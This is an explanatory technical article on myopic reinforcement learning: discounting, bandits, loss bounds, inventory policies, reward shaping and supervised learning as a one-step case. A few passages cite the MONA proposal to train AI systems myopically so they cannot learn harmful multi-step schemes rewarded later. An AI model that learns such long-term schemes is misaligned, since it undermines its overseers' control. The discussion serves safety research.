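# Myopic reinforcement learning: maximising only the next reward, and supervised learning as a special case

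## What does it mean to optimise only the next reward?

Myopic reinforcement learning trains a decision-making program to maximise only the reward that comes directly after each action. The training ignores the action's effects on later rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the method behind programs that play Go and control robots, also takes those effects into account, and much of the field's difficulty comes from doing this well.

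Textbooks tend to present myopic reinforcement learning as the extreme case in which things go wrong. But advertising systems and some clinical trials use something very close to it, and the ordinary training of image classifiers is a special case of it under certain conditions. A few safety researchers want to use it deliberately, so that powerful AI systems do not learn schemes that are rewarded only many steps later. It helps to specify what the learner maximises before judging the approach, because "myopic" has several meanings in the literature, and the same system can be myopic under one and not under another.

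### The basic vocabulary

In reinforcement learning, an agent, which is a program that makes decisions, acts on an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position on a board or the web page a visitor has open. The agent picks an action and receives a reward, a single number where higher is better, and the environment moves to its next state. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy may be random, so that in a given state the agent turns left seven times out of ten, for example. Training changes the policy so that the agent receives more reward.

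Reinforcement learning is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, which adds the assumption that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. This is less restrictive than it seems, because one can always define the state as the entire history so far, as Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, a survey of the statistical problems that arise in practice.

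Supervised learning has a simpler setup. The program is trained on a set of inputs, each labelled with the correct answer, such as a photograph labelled "cat". The program produces an answer, a loss function measures how bad the answer was, and training adjusts the program to reduce the average loss. For sorting things into categories, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the program gave to the correct answer. A probability of 0.8 on the correct label gives a loss of 0.22, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. In the standard setting, the program's answer doesn't affect which input comes next, and the label gives the correct answer even when the program gets it wrong. In reinforcement learning, the learner's actions generally affect what it faces next, and it receives a reward only for the action it took.

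An agent that acts for many steps collects a stream of rewards, and comparing two streams takes a single figure for each. That figure is the return. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma), the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by γ. Murphy gives two reasons for discounting. First, it keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. A constant reward of R at every step, for example, adds up to R/(1−γ). Second, it favours reaching rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it takes 15 steps to reach, and 0.84 if it takes 17.

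One can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues after each step, whatever the agent does. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards before the interaction ends then equals the expected discounted sum over an endless future. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) set out this identity in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*. The interaction lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, which Gazi and colleagues use as the "effective horizon" of a discounted problem. This is 100 steps at γ = 0.99, ten at 0.9, two at 0.5, and one at 0.

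Most environments involve chance, so the agent maximises the expected return. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy, and Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The advantage of the action, Q(s,a) − V(s), is how much its expected return exceeds the policy's average return from that state.

### Two objectives side by side

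The formula for the return has a handy property. Today's return is today's reward plus γ times tomorrow's return, so a choice that looks as if it needed the whole future splits into two parts. The ordinary agent and the myopic one then differ in a single term:

- ordinary objective: choose a to maximise r(s,a) + γE[V(s′)]
- myopic objective: choose a to maximise r(s,a)

In the first line, s′ is the next state, E is the average over possible next states, and V is the value of continuing as well as possible from there. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), mostly at Google DeepMind, propose myopic training as a safety measure. They give the same two objectives in slightly different notation, and note that setting γ to 0 or, equivalently, cutting the horizon to a single step turns the first into the second.

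A myopic objective leaves out the effect of the action a on the next state s′. The agent can still make full use of the past, and its policy can be an arbitrarily complex function of the present state. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) illustrates the problem with an agent that must travel to an object before it receives any reward. With γ = 0, every move except the last has the same reward as standing still, which is zero, so the objective gives the agent no reason to set out.

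In training, myopic and ordinary methods differ in which rewards they credit to an action. Policy gradient methods, for example, sample actions and then raise the probability of those that earned more reward. Suppose the agent tried some action and the rewards from that moment on were 0, 2, 2 and 2. An ordinary method credits the action with 0 + 2γ + 2γ² + 2γ³, while a myopic method credits it with only the first reward, 0. (Many versions first subtract an estimate of V, which turns the credit into an advantage, but the methods still differ in the same way.) The number of steps of reward that training credits to an action is the optimisation horizon, and a myopic objective is one whose horizon is 1. This definition describes the objective, not how the trained system behaves.

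### Take or invest

A small example shows what an agent can lose by maximising only the next reward. The agent starts in state A and can choose between two actions. "Take" gives a reward of 1 and leaves it in A. "Invest" gives a reward of 0 and moves it to state B, where it receives a reward of 2 at every step for ever.

Always taking gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted return of 1/(1−γ). Investing gives 0 on the first step and 2 on every step after that, for a discounted return of 2γ/(1−γ). Investing therefore has the higher return exactly when 2γ > 1, or γ > 0.5.

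| Discount factor γ | Take for ever | Invest now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 198 |

A compromise, such as taking for a while and investing later, cannot have a higher value than the better of the two columns, because its value is always a weighted average of them.

The advantage shows the same effect for an agent that currently always takes. At γ = 0.9, its value in A is 10 and switching to "invest" would bring 18, an advantage of +8. At γ = 0, the same switch has an advantage of −1. Training with γ = 0.9 therefore pushes the agent towards B, while training with γ = 0 keeps it in A, where it faces the same comparison at every step. It continues to earn half the reward per step that it could get, even though each decision is correct by the standard used in training.

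Researchers have built longer versions of this dilemma to test agents. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) uses an environment in which the agent can at any point take a small instant reward, which sends it back to the start. If it instead keeps choosing a second action, it receives almost nothing until the Nth step, when it receives a large reward. The large reward is more than N times the small one, so waiting earns more in total, and an agent's choices show whether it is far-sighted or myopic.

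### What people mean by "myopic"

Murphy calls an agent with γ = 0 "completely myopic", which is the strictest sense of the word. Defining myopia as an optimisation horizon of one step gives the same ranking of actions in every state, as long as the length of a step stays fixed.

A contextual bandit differs from myopic reinforcement learning, although people often mention the two together. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees an input (the context), picks an action and gets a reward, and the action has no effect on the inputs that follow. Gazi and colleagues define it as a Markov decision process with a horizon of one. Murphy gives the example of online advertising, where the context is the page a visitor is reading, the action is the advertisement to show, and the reward is a click.

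Setting γ = 0 determines what a learner maximises, whereas a contextual bandit is a type of environment, so either can occur without the other. Take-or-invest is not a bandit because investing changes the state, which is also why a learner with γ = 0 does badly there. People also use "bandit" for the algorithms they run on bandit environments, which Gazi and colleagues find confusing. They give two medical examples where the distinction matters. In a clinical trial that assigns each new patient to a treatment based on earlier patients' results, a bandit is a reasonable model because every patient is a fresh draw and gets one decision. But if a phone app prompts one person to go for a walk several times a day for months, a badly timed prompt may lead the person to delete the app. Gazi and colleagues think this environment is unlikely to be a contextual bandit. A developer can still run a bandit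 algorithm on it, but the learner will then ignore the later effects of its actions.

The third meaning is looser. Knox and Stone, in *Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward*, call an agent myopic if it highly discounts future reward, which leaves open how heavy the discounting must be.

Denis (2019), in *Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, a paper marked as work in progress, tries to close that gap. Denis asks whether γ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is myopic if γ = 0 is, and answers with a threshold that depends on the task. The threshold comes from an older idea, Blackwell optimality, which Dewanto and Gallagher define formally: a policy is Blackwell optimal if there is some critical discount factor below 1 such that the policy is optimal at every value from there up to 1. Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many states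 and actions. Denis calls a discount factor myopic if it is below the critical one. In take-or-invest the critical value is 0.5, so 0, 0.3 and 0.49 are all equally myopic under this definition.

Denis's own example shows how demanding this standard can be. An agent can stay where it is and get a tiny reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place where it gets a reward of 1 at every step. Walking is better only if γ^H exceeds ε. (Take-or-invest is this problem with H = 1 and a nearby reward half the size of the distant one.) With ε = 0.01, γ must exceed about 0.955 for a walk of 100 steps to be better, and about 0.995 for a walk of 1,000 steps. Denis remarks that practitioners mostly set γ around 0.9, usually without giving a reason. By his definition that choice is myopic in both worlds, even though 0.9 doesn't look myopic at first sight.

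The relative definition differs from the strict one in two cases. The first is a contextual bandit, where the best action is the same at every discount factor, so the critical value is 0 and no discount factor lies below it. Murphy would call an agent with γ = 0 completely myopic there, but by Denis's definition it is not myopic. The second case is a world in which the discounting is real. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish problems where γ is part of the situation, such as an interest rate or a risk of shutdown, from problems where the designer adds it for convenience. If take-or-invest had a 70% chance of ending after every step, γ = 0.3 would be correct. Taking would be worth 1.43 and investing 0.86, so an agent that invested would be making a mistake. Denis's definition would still label 0.3 as myopic, because it uses the most patient policy as the standard however long the world is likely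 to last.

The strict sense is useful for describing training because anyone can read γ or the horizon from the training code, whereas finding the critical discount factor generally requires solving the task first.

### Greedy is not the same as short-sighted

The word "greedy" often causes confusion because it has two meanings. Farquhar and colleagues note that people sometimes describe the myopic policy as greedy, and Murphy warns that an agent with too small a γ becomes too greedy. In the technical sense used in reinforcement learning, a greedy agent picks the action with the highest score, without experimenting. Whether such an agent is myopic depends on what the scores measure.

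In state A, the immediate reward is 1 for "take" and 0 for "invest". With γ = 0.9 and the best possible play afterwards, the long-run value, Q, is 17.2 for "take" (1 now, plus 0.9 times the 18 that remains available) and 18 for "invest". An agent that is greedy on immediate reward chooses "take" forever, while one that is greedy on Q invests at once. Both simply pick the larger number, without planning at the moment of choice. The second agent acts with foresight because Q already includes future rewards. Many standard algorithms likewise learn Q over a long horizon and then act greedily on it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a recent textbook, puts confusing reward with value first in a list of practical pitfalls.

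Someone could therefore make a myopic learner invest, without changing its horizon, by giving it the long-run values as its immediate rewards.

### Giving up reward in order to learn

The other confusion concerns exploration. Suppose one slot machine is known to pay 0.6 per pull on average. A second pays either 1 on every pull or nothing on every pull, and the two cases are equally likely. The second machine's expected payout is 0.5, so a learner that maximises only the next reward always pulls the first machine and expects to earn 6 over ten pulls. A learner that starts with the second machine expects only 0.5 from that pull, but it then knows which machine is better and expects 0.8 from each of the remaining nine pulls, for a total of 7.7.

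This is the dilemma between exploration, trying an action with an uncertain reward to learn about it, and exploitation, choosing the action that looks best on present knowledge. Some learners act at random a small fraction of the time. Others experiment for a fixed period and then commit to the action that did best. More refined learners favour the action with the highest plausible reward, or choose each action with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. Gazi and colleagues describe the usual measure of performance, regret, which is the difference between the total reward the best policy would have earned and the total the learner earned while still learning. Regret is summed over many rounds even in a bandit, where actions don't change the world.

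A bandit learner seeks a myopic policy, because once the payoffs are known, the best action in each round is the one with the largest immediate reward. The learning procedure is not myopic, since it gives up reward now for more in later rounds. Murphy's treatment explains how both can be true by treating the learner's beliefs about the payoffs as a state that every pull updates. In this enlarged problem, actions have lasting effects, and exploring corresponds to "invest" because it gives less reward now but leads to a better-informed state. A learner that also applied γ = 0 to the enlarged problem would pull the first machine for ever.

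Schuurmans and Greenwald (1999), in *Efficient Exploration for Optimizing Immediate Reward*, write that learning to maximise immediate reward is easier than full reinforcement learning, because the learner need not cope with changing states, but fundamentally harder than supervised learning, because the learner gets less feedback. A label gives full feedback, revealing how every possible answer would have scored, whereas a reward gives bandit feedback, the score of only the answer the learner gave, so the learner has to try other answers to find out how they score. The paper compares two approaches. The learner can build a model of the rewards and use it to choose actions, which lets experience with one action inform its estimates of others. Or it can search directly among policies, which avoids learning details about actions that would never be best. Neither approach is better in every case,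 and the paper proposes hybrids of the two.

### How much behaviour is one step?

Every definition so far depends on what counts as a step, and steps seldom have natural boundaries. We can't tell from a discount factor how far ahead an agent looks in time unless we also know how long a step lasts. Murphy gives the example of a controller that acts every tenth of a second. At γ = 0.95, its effective horizon is 20 steps, or two seconds. Gazi and colleagues mention systems that decide every millisecond and others that decide twice a day. For the latter, the same discount factor gives a horizon of ten days.

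This matters even more at the myopic extreme, because a one-step horizon covers only as much behaviour as the designer includes in a step. Suppose an action in take-or-invest is now a plan for three consecutive moves, and its reward is the sum of the three rewards. Taking three times earns 3, investing on the first move earns 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, and no other plan earns more than 3. An agent with γ = 0 now invests because its next reward includes the later payoffs, even though neither the world nor the discount factor has changed.

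Language models are a less clear-cut but more important case. Suppose an assistant spends an hour repairing a program, writing a dozen answers of a few hundred words each.

- If a step is one word with its own score, a word gets no credit for the sentence that it makes possible.
- If a step is a whole answer, the score of the answer reaches back to its opening word. The first answer still gets no credit for making the second one easier.
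- If a step is the finished repair, with one score at the end, the opening word of the first answer shares in the credit for a program that works an hour later.

All three are formally myopic, with a horizon of one step, but the last is as far-sighted as ordinary reinforcement learning over the full hour. A description of training as myopic is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what counts as one step.

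Farquhar and colleagues limit this freedom somewhat by ending a step wherever a reward arrives or the environment gives a response that the policy could take into account. An answer written without interruption is therefore one step, while an hour of repairs, with test results and a user's replies coming in between, is many steps, even if the only score arrives at the end. The distinction matters where chance plays a part, because an agent that settles three moves in advance cannot react to what it meets after the first. A three-move plan loses nothing in take-or-invest, where nothing is left to chance. Farquhar and colleagues add that most environments have a natural unit, such as one turn of dialogue or one web request, and that choosing a smaller step is closely related to choosing a shorter horizon.

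### Horizons between one step and for ever

A designer can also choose a horizon between the two extremes by crediting each action with the rewards of h steps, including its own, and nothing after that. In take-or-invest without discounting, taking then earns h and investing earns 2(h−1). Taking wins 1 to 0 at h = 1, the two tie at h = 2, and investing wins from h = 3 onwards. The two actions also tied at a discount factor of 0.5, which has an effective horizon of two steps, so in this example the preferred action changes at the same horizon under both methods.

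Discounting and a short horizon limit the influence of later rewards in different ways. Discounting gives later rewards less weight, but never zero weight if γ is above 0. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away keeps about a thousandth of its value, so a reward of 2,000 counts for nearly 2, enough to outweigh a reward of 1 today. However small γ is, a large enough later reward can change the agent's choice. With a horizon of two steps, the next two rewards count in full, and a reward ten steps away gets no direct credit, whatever its size. Farquhar and colleagues, who are concerned about agents learning harmful long-term plans, stress this contrast when they describe M-step myopia, an intermediate version of their method.

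Farquhar and colleagues also point out that when the horizon is longer than one step, rewards beyond it can still influence an action indirectly. With a horizon of two, training credits each action with the next two rewards. The first action's credit therefore includes the second reward, which depends on the second action. The third reward shapes that second action, and so affects the credit the first action receives. The fourth reward shapes the third action in the same way, and so on. Farquhar and colleagues expect the effect to be hard to predict, but probably more benign than optimising the distant rewards directly. It doesn't arise with a horizon of one step, because later actions can't change the only reward that an action is credited with.

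## When does the best next reward also give the best long run?

At γ = 0.9, a myopic agent in take-or-invest gets a return of 10 when it could have got 18. In a contextual bandit, the same kind of agent loses no return. The loss depends on how much the agent's actions influence the next state and how much later rewards depend on that state. Together, these two quantities set an upper limit on how much return a myopic agent can lose.

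### A ceiling on the loss

Write V\*(s) and Q\*(s,a) for the values V(s) and Q(s,a) under the best possible policy. Suppose the best action in some state is a\*, but a myopic agent picks m, the action with the highest immediate reward. If it did this once and then acted perfectly, it would lose

Q\*(s,a\*) − Q\*(s,m) = r(s,a\*) − r(s,m) + γ(E[V\*(s′) | a\*] − E[V\*(s′) | m])

No action has a higher immediate reward than m, so r(s,a\*) − r(s,m) is zero or negative. If choosing m instead of a\* reduces the long-run reward, the next state must therefore be worth more on average after a\* than after m.

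The size of the difference depends on two numbers. The first is the span of V\*, which is the gap between its values in the best and worst states. The second, δ, is the largest total-variation distance between the next-state distributions of two actions taken in the same state. This is the most that changing the action can alter the probability of landing in any given group of states. If all actions in each state lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, δ is 0. If two actions in some state have no possible next state in common, δ is 1.

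Switching actions moves at most a fraction δ of the probability, and moving it from the worst state to the best gains at most span(V\*). One myopic choice therefore loses at most γ·δ·span(V\*). An agent that is myopic at every step can lose that much each time, and the discounted sum of those losses gives

total loss ≤ γ·δ·span(V\*)/(1−γ)

In take-or-invest at γ = 0.9, V\* is 18 in A and 20 in B, so the span is 2. The two actions in A lead to different states with certainty, so δ is 1. The bound is 0.9 × 1 × 2/0.1 = 18, while the actual loss is 18 − 10 = 8. The bound is too high because it leaves out the immediate reward from taking. Each time the agent takes, it gains 1 now but gives up 1.8 in discounted future value, a net loss of 0.8. Over all steps, the discounted loss is 0.8/0.1 = 8. The bound is also not much help here because 18 is the most the agent could earn from A.

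It becomes nearly exact when the immediate advantage is small. If the reward for "take" is cut from 1 to 0.01, the myopic agent still takes for ever, because 0.01 is more than 0. It now earns 0.1 in total, 17.9 less than the best policy. Myopia therefore loses the most reward when the immediate advantage is trivial, as in the problem Denis describes, where a tiny reward nearby keeps the agent from a large one far away. *Strategies for Milestone-driven Start-ups in Multi-activity Settings* (2026) describes a business version of this problem. An entrepreneur chooses among activities on the way to a milestone that pays a large reward, and the myopic policy always uses the most cost-effective activity. In some scenarios, this policy falls short of the best one by an amount arbitrarily close to the entire milestone reward.

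The loss shrinks when actions have less influence. If investing succeeds only one time in five, and otherwise leaves the agent in A with no reward, δ falls to 0.2. The best policy is still to keep investing until it works, but its value is now only 12.9, so the myopic policy loses 2.9 instead of 8. If investing succeeds one time in ten, taking is also better in the long run, and the loss is zero even though the bound is still 9.

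When δ = 0, as in a contextual bandit, the loss is zero whatever the rewards are. The loss is also zero if every state has the same value, because then it doesn't matter where the agent ends up. *Percentile Policies for Tracking of Markovian Random Processes with Asymmetric Cost* (2017) lists related cases for a decision-maker tracking a randomly changing quantity. The myopic policy is optimal if the discount factor is zero, if each value is an independent draw from the same distribution, or if the process always moves to one known value. In the last two cases, what the decision-maker observes today doesn't improve its guess for tomorrow.

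*On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) gives more refined bounds for horizons longer than one step. These limit the loss from planning over too short a horizon with an accurate model of the environment. Some depend only on the rewards, some only on the transitions between states (as δ does), and some on how the two interact. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (2024) studies the same kind of structural quantity for agents that see only part of the state.

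### Cases where actions matter and myopia still wins

Myopia can be optimal even when δ is large, because the action with the best immediate reward may also lead to the best state. *Voluntary Renewable Programs* (2026) proves this for a model in which a programme adds renewable capacity each period until it reaches a target, and the reward is the capacity added that period. A programme that always expands as much as it can never has less capacity than one that holds back, so it reaches the target at least as early as any other.

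Inventory problems are a less obvious case, and operations researchers have studied them since the 1960s. Consider a shop that restocks every morning at a cost of 10 per unit, with immediate delivery. Overnight, each unsold unit costs 1 to store, and each unit still owed to a customer costs 7 in lost goodwill. Daily demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and γ is 0.9 per day. Today's order affects tomorrow's stock.

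If the shop minimised only today's bill, it would never order anything, because a unit costs 10 and saves at most 7 today. The queue of waiting customers would grow without limit. Myopic policies in the inventory literature avoid this by valuing leftover stock at its full purchase price, as *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* explains. In the example, having one more unit tomorrow morning saves a purchase of 10, which is worth 9 today, so the net cost of buying a unit today instead of tomorrow is 1.

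Suppose the shop starts the day with 8 units instead of 7. The extra unit costs 1, plus an expected 0.7 in storage, because there is a 70% chance that demand is 7 or less. It saves an expected 2.1 in goodwill (a 30% chance of saving 7), for a net gain of 0.4. A ninth unit would cost 1 + 0.8 and save only 1.4, so it isn't worth having. The shop should therefore bring its stock up to 8 every morning, a rule known as a base-stock policy.

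This rule is optimal over an endless future, even though the shop worked it out from a single day. At least one customer comes every day, so the shop starts each day with at most 7 units and always has to buy more. Each unit left over today therefore saves a purchase tomorrow, and valuing it at full price is exactly right. That valuation stops being exact when demand falls. On the last day of the season, for example, leftover stock saves no future purchase, and a shop that still values it at full price orders too much. *The Finite Horizon Nonstationary Stochastic Inventory Problem* reports more generally that myopic policies are optimal when demand is increasing over time, and that in some other situations they give an upper bound on the right stock level.

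Veinott (1965), in *Optimal Policy for a Multi-Product, Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem*, gave conditions under which a base-stock policy is optimal and its levels are easy to calculate, even with many products, delivery delays and changing demand. Ignall and Veinott (1969), in *Optimality of Myopic Inventory Policies for Several Substitute Products*, found new conditions under which minimising only the current period's expected cost is optimal over a whole sequence of periods, whatever the initial stock.

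Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, extended the idea beyond inventories. His main conditions are:

- Each reward is the sum of a term f(s) for the current state and a term g(a) for the action.
- The probabilities of the next state depend on the action but not on the current state.
- The best action in a suitable one-period problem can be repeated for ever.

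These conditions work because the action alone determines the probability of each next state. We can therefore credit the next state's term, f(s′), to the action that led there. Each action then has a score, g(a) + γE[f(s′) | a], that doesn't depend on anything that happened before, and the total is largest when every action has the highest possible score. In the shop, the action is the stock level after ordering, and f(s) is 10 times the stock on hand, because that is how much the stock saves in purchases. Take-or-invest doesn't meet the conditions, because "take" leaves the agent in whichever state it was in, A or B.

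It is easy to state such theorems with assumptions that are slightly too weak. *A Note on "Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games"* gives an example showing that Sobel's assumptions were too weak, and proposes stronger ones that make myopic policies optimal from every initial state. In *A Correction for "Optimal Policy for a Multiproduct Dynamic, Nonstationary Inventory Problem"*, Veinott acknowledged that two theorems in his 1965 paper were false as stated and needed a stronger hypothesis.

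The list of problems with myopic solutions has grown since. *Myopic Solutions of Affine Dynamic Models* (Sobel, 1990) added models of fish farming and of competing firms that advertise, and *Myopic Solutions of Homogeneous Sequential Decision Processes* added models of revenue management and investment. Myopic solutions are attractive because a series of one-period problems is much easier to solve than one long problem. But "myopic" in this literature often means maximising a one-period score that already includes a value for the next state. An agent with γ = 0 and the shop's raw daily costs as its reward would still never order anything.

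### Putting the future into the reward

The shop's accounting is a special case of a general method for changing rewards, potential-based shaping. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, credit it to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell. The designer picks a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, and replaces the reward with

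r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping doesn't change the best policy for an agent that optimises the full discounted return. Over successive steps, the +γΦ(s′) from one step cancels the −Φ(s) of the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Designers normally use shaping to speed up learning where rewards are rare. In small grid-world experiments, Laidlaw and colleagues used potentials such as the number of open doors and the negative of the distance to the goal ignoring obstacles.

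For a myopic agent nothing cancels, because it looks at only one step, so shaping can change what it does. The most useful potential is V\* itself. The expected shaped reward is then r(s,a) + γE[V\*(s′)] − V\*(s), which equals Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s), the advantage of the action under the best policy. It is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. In state A of take-or-invest, the shaped rewards are:

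- take: 1 + 0.9 × 18 − 18 = −0.8
- invest: 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0

The myopic agent now invests. The same reasoning works in any Markov decision process, so some immediate reward always makes a myopic agent act optimally. Choosing the reward this way requires knowing V\*, and computing V\* is the hard part of ordinary reinforcement learning. In problems that meet Sobel's conditions, the designer can avoid computing V\*. Setting Φ(s) = f(s) makes the shaped reward equal to Sobel's one-period score, and the designer can read f from the reward function without solving the decision problem.

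An approximate V\* can be good enough. The shaped problem has the same transitions as the original, and its optimal values are V\* − Φ, so the earlier bound applies with span(V\* − Φ) in place of span(V\*). An error that is the same in every state therefore does no harm, and only the differences between states matter. In take-or-invest, the true gap between V\*(B) and V\*(A) is 2, but the myopic agent invests whenever Φ(B) exceeds Φ(A) by more than 1.11. If the designer sets the gap at 1.5, the agent acts optimally. If the gap is 1, the agent takes instead, and its return is 8 below optimal, within the bound of 9.

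A bad potential can also mislead a myopic agent where it would not mislead a far-sighted one. Suppose state B actually gives a reward of 0.5 per step, but the designer still uses Φ(A) = 18 and Φ(B) = 20. Shaping never changes a far-sighted agent's ranking of policies, so that agent keeps taking, which is now correct. The myopic agent invests and gets a return of 4.5 instead of 10. The myopic agent depends entirely on the designer's estimate of the future, whether this comes from a formula or from a human overseer's judgement.

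### How far a little look-ahead goes

A rough estimate of the future may be enough if it ranks the actions correctly. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a very rough one on 155 deterministic environments from three standard collections: 67 based on Atari games, 55 on levels of the Procgen games and 33 on MiniGrid grid worlds. Each lasted between 10 and 200 steps. The researchers listed every reachable state, which let them calculate exact values.

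Their estimate scores each action by the total reward the agent would earn on average if it took that action and then acted at random until the end of the episode. The agent picks the action with the highest score. In take-or-invest at γ = 0.9, "take" scores 16.5 and "invest" scores 18, so the agent invests. This rule was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments, or 67%. It was optimal in 80 of the 95 environments where PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps, but in only 24 of the 60 where PPO failed.

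The agent deliberates about only one action, but the scores include rewards up to the end of the episode, so this result is not a success for myopia. Laidlaw and colleagues also calculated how many steps of reward an agent must consider if it ignores all later rewards, which is much closer to the horizons discussed so far. One step was enough in an easy maze level, but such cases were rare. In a 50-step version of the Atari game Freeway, the random-play rule was optimal, while an agent that ignored later rewards had to look 44 steps ahead. If a designer moves all the rewards to the end of an episode, the random-play scores stay the same, but an agent with a short horizon sees only zeros.

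When the simple rule fails, an agent can plan its next k actions exhaustively and use random play only after that. Laidlaw and colleagues combine k with the number of random trials needed to tell good plans from bad ones, and call the result the effective horizon, H. (Gazi and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity, 1/(1−γ).) If each step offers A actions and an episode lasts T steps, their planning algorithm needs T²A^H steps of experience. H was smaller than the reward-only horizon in 82% of the environments. Across the environments that PPO solved, the amount of training predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amount.

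Random play is a poor guide when success requires a long, exact sequence of actions. The same paper gives the example of a ten-step game with two actions per step. One opening move gives a reward of 0.75 immediately and nothing later. The other leads to a reward of 1, but only if all nine remaining moves are right. Random play gets them all right once in 512 attempts on average, so the better opening's expected reward under random play is about 0.002. Even an agent that plans nine moves and leaves only the last to chance values that opening at 0.5, so it still chooses the 0.75.

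The 155 environments are also deterministic and fairly short. To test longer games, the researchers ran the one-action version of their algorithm on seven deterministic Atari games of up to 27,000 steps. It beat both PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, in two games, and at least one of them in three more.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) then added randomness to the original 155 environments by giving each step a 25% probability of repeating the previous action. It also relaxed the standard for success to a return 95% of the way from the worst possible to the best. The random-play rule met this standard in more than half of the environments, and one to four more rounds of planning were enough in many others. A learning algorithm built on this principle did as well as PPO and DQN in 85% of the environments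 that both solved, and never succeeded where both failed.

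## In what sense is supervised learning a special case of reinforcement learning?

An agent loses nothing by maximising only its next reward if its actions don't affect the next state. Supervised learning normally meets this condition, since labelling a photograph "cat" doesn't change which photograph comes next. We can therefore rewrite a supervised task as a reinforcement learning task with a horizon of one step. Researchers agree on this but disagree about how much it matters. Part of the confusion is that we can rewrite the same task in two ways, which reward different behaviour.

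### The construction

Take a program that reads handwritten digits. Each part of the supervised task becomes a part of a reinforcement learning task:

- The state is the input, an image that comes from a fixed distribution.
- The action is the program's answer.
- The reward is minus the loss. In the simplest case, the program gets 1 for the correct digit and 0 for any other.
- The next state is a fresh image from the same distribution, whatever the program answered.

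The discount factor γ then has no effect on the ranking of answers, because the expected value of the next state is the same for every answer. Thomas, a user of the forum AI Stack Exchange, proposed almost the same translation in 2023 and set γ to 0, but any other value would have given the same ranking.

Two conditions make supervised learning a special case of reinforcement learning. The first is that the program's answers don't influence its inputs, which makes the task a contextual bandit. Some predictors break this condition, such as a traffic forecast that drivers react to. The second is full feedback, which means the program learns what reward every possible answer would have earned. If a program that classifies images of digits answers 3 when the image shows a 7, a reward of 0 rules out only the 3, while the label shows what all ten digits would have earned. An online advertising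 system may meet the first condition but not the second, since a visitor who ignores an advertisement for shoes doesn't reveal whether one for books would have earned a click.

People sometimes disagree about what an image shows, so labels can be inconsistent. Each label then gives the reward that every answer would have earned on that occasion, but the program still has to average over many examples to find the best answer. The two ways of rewriting the task differ in exactly these cases.

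### Answering and forecasting

Suppose 70% of people label a certain kind of smudged image "1" and the other 30% label it "7". The program gives probability q to "1" and 1 − q to "7".

In one version of the task, the action is a single digit, which the program draws at random from its own probabilities. It earns 1 if the digit matches the label and 0 otherwise. If the label is "1" with probability 0.7 and the program answers "1" with probability q, the expected reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. This increases with q, so the best policy is to answer "1" every time, which gives an accuracy of 0.70. Answering in proportion to the labels, with q = 0.7, gives an accuracy of only 0.58.

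In the other version, the action is the full set of forecast probabilities, and the reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the forecast gives probability q to a label that occurs 70% of the time, the expected reward is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q). Its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, so the best policy is to report the true proportions. The cross-entropy loss is the negative of this reward, so this version is the same as ordinary classifier training.

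| Probability given to "1" | Expected 0/1 reward | Expected log reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | −0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.70 | −1.39 |
| 1 | 0.70 | −∞ |

A forecast of 0.7 is also enough to answer well, because anyone who reads it can pick "1" and be right 70% of the time. But a program that maximises accuracy gives "1" a probability of 1 whether the labels split 70/30 or 51/49, so its output doesn't show how uncertain the answer is.

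The forecasting version also needs no random sampling. Once the label arrives, the reward is a known, smooth function of the forecast, so training can calculate directly how to change the forecast to increase the reward. Standard policy gradient methods instead compare randomly chosen actions. Thomas tried to apply REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, to a program whose prediction involves no chance. The update formula fails there because it divides by the probability of the action and requires probability to be spread over several actions.

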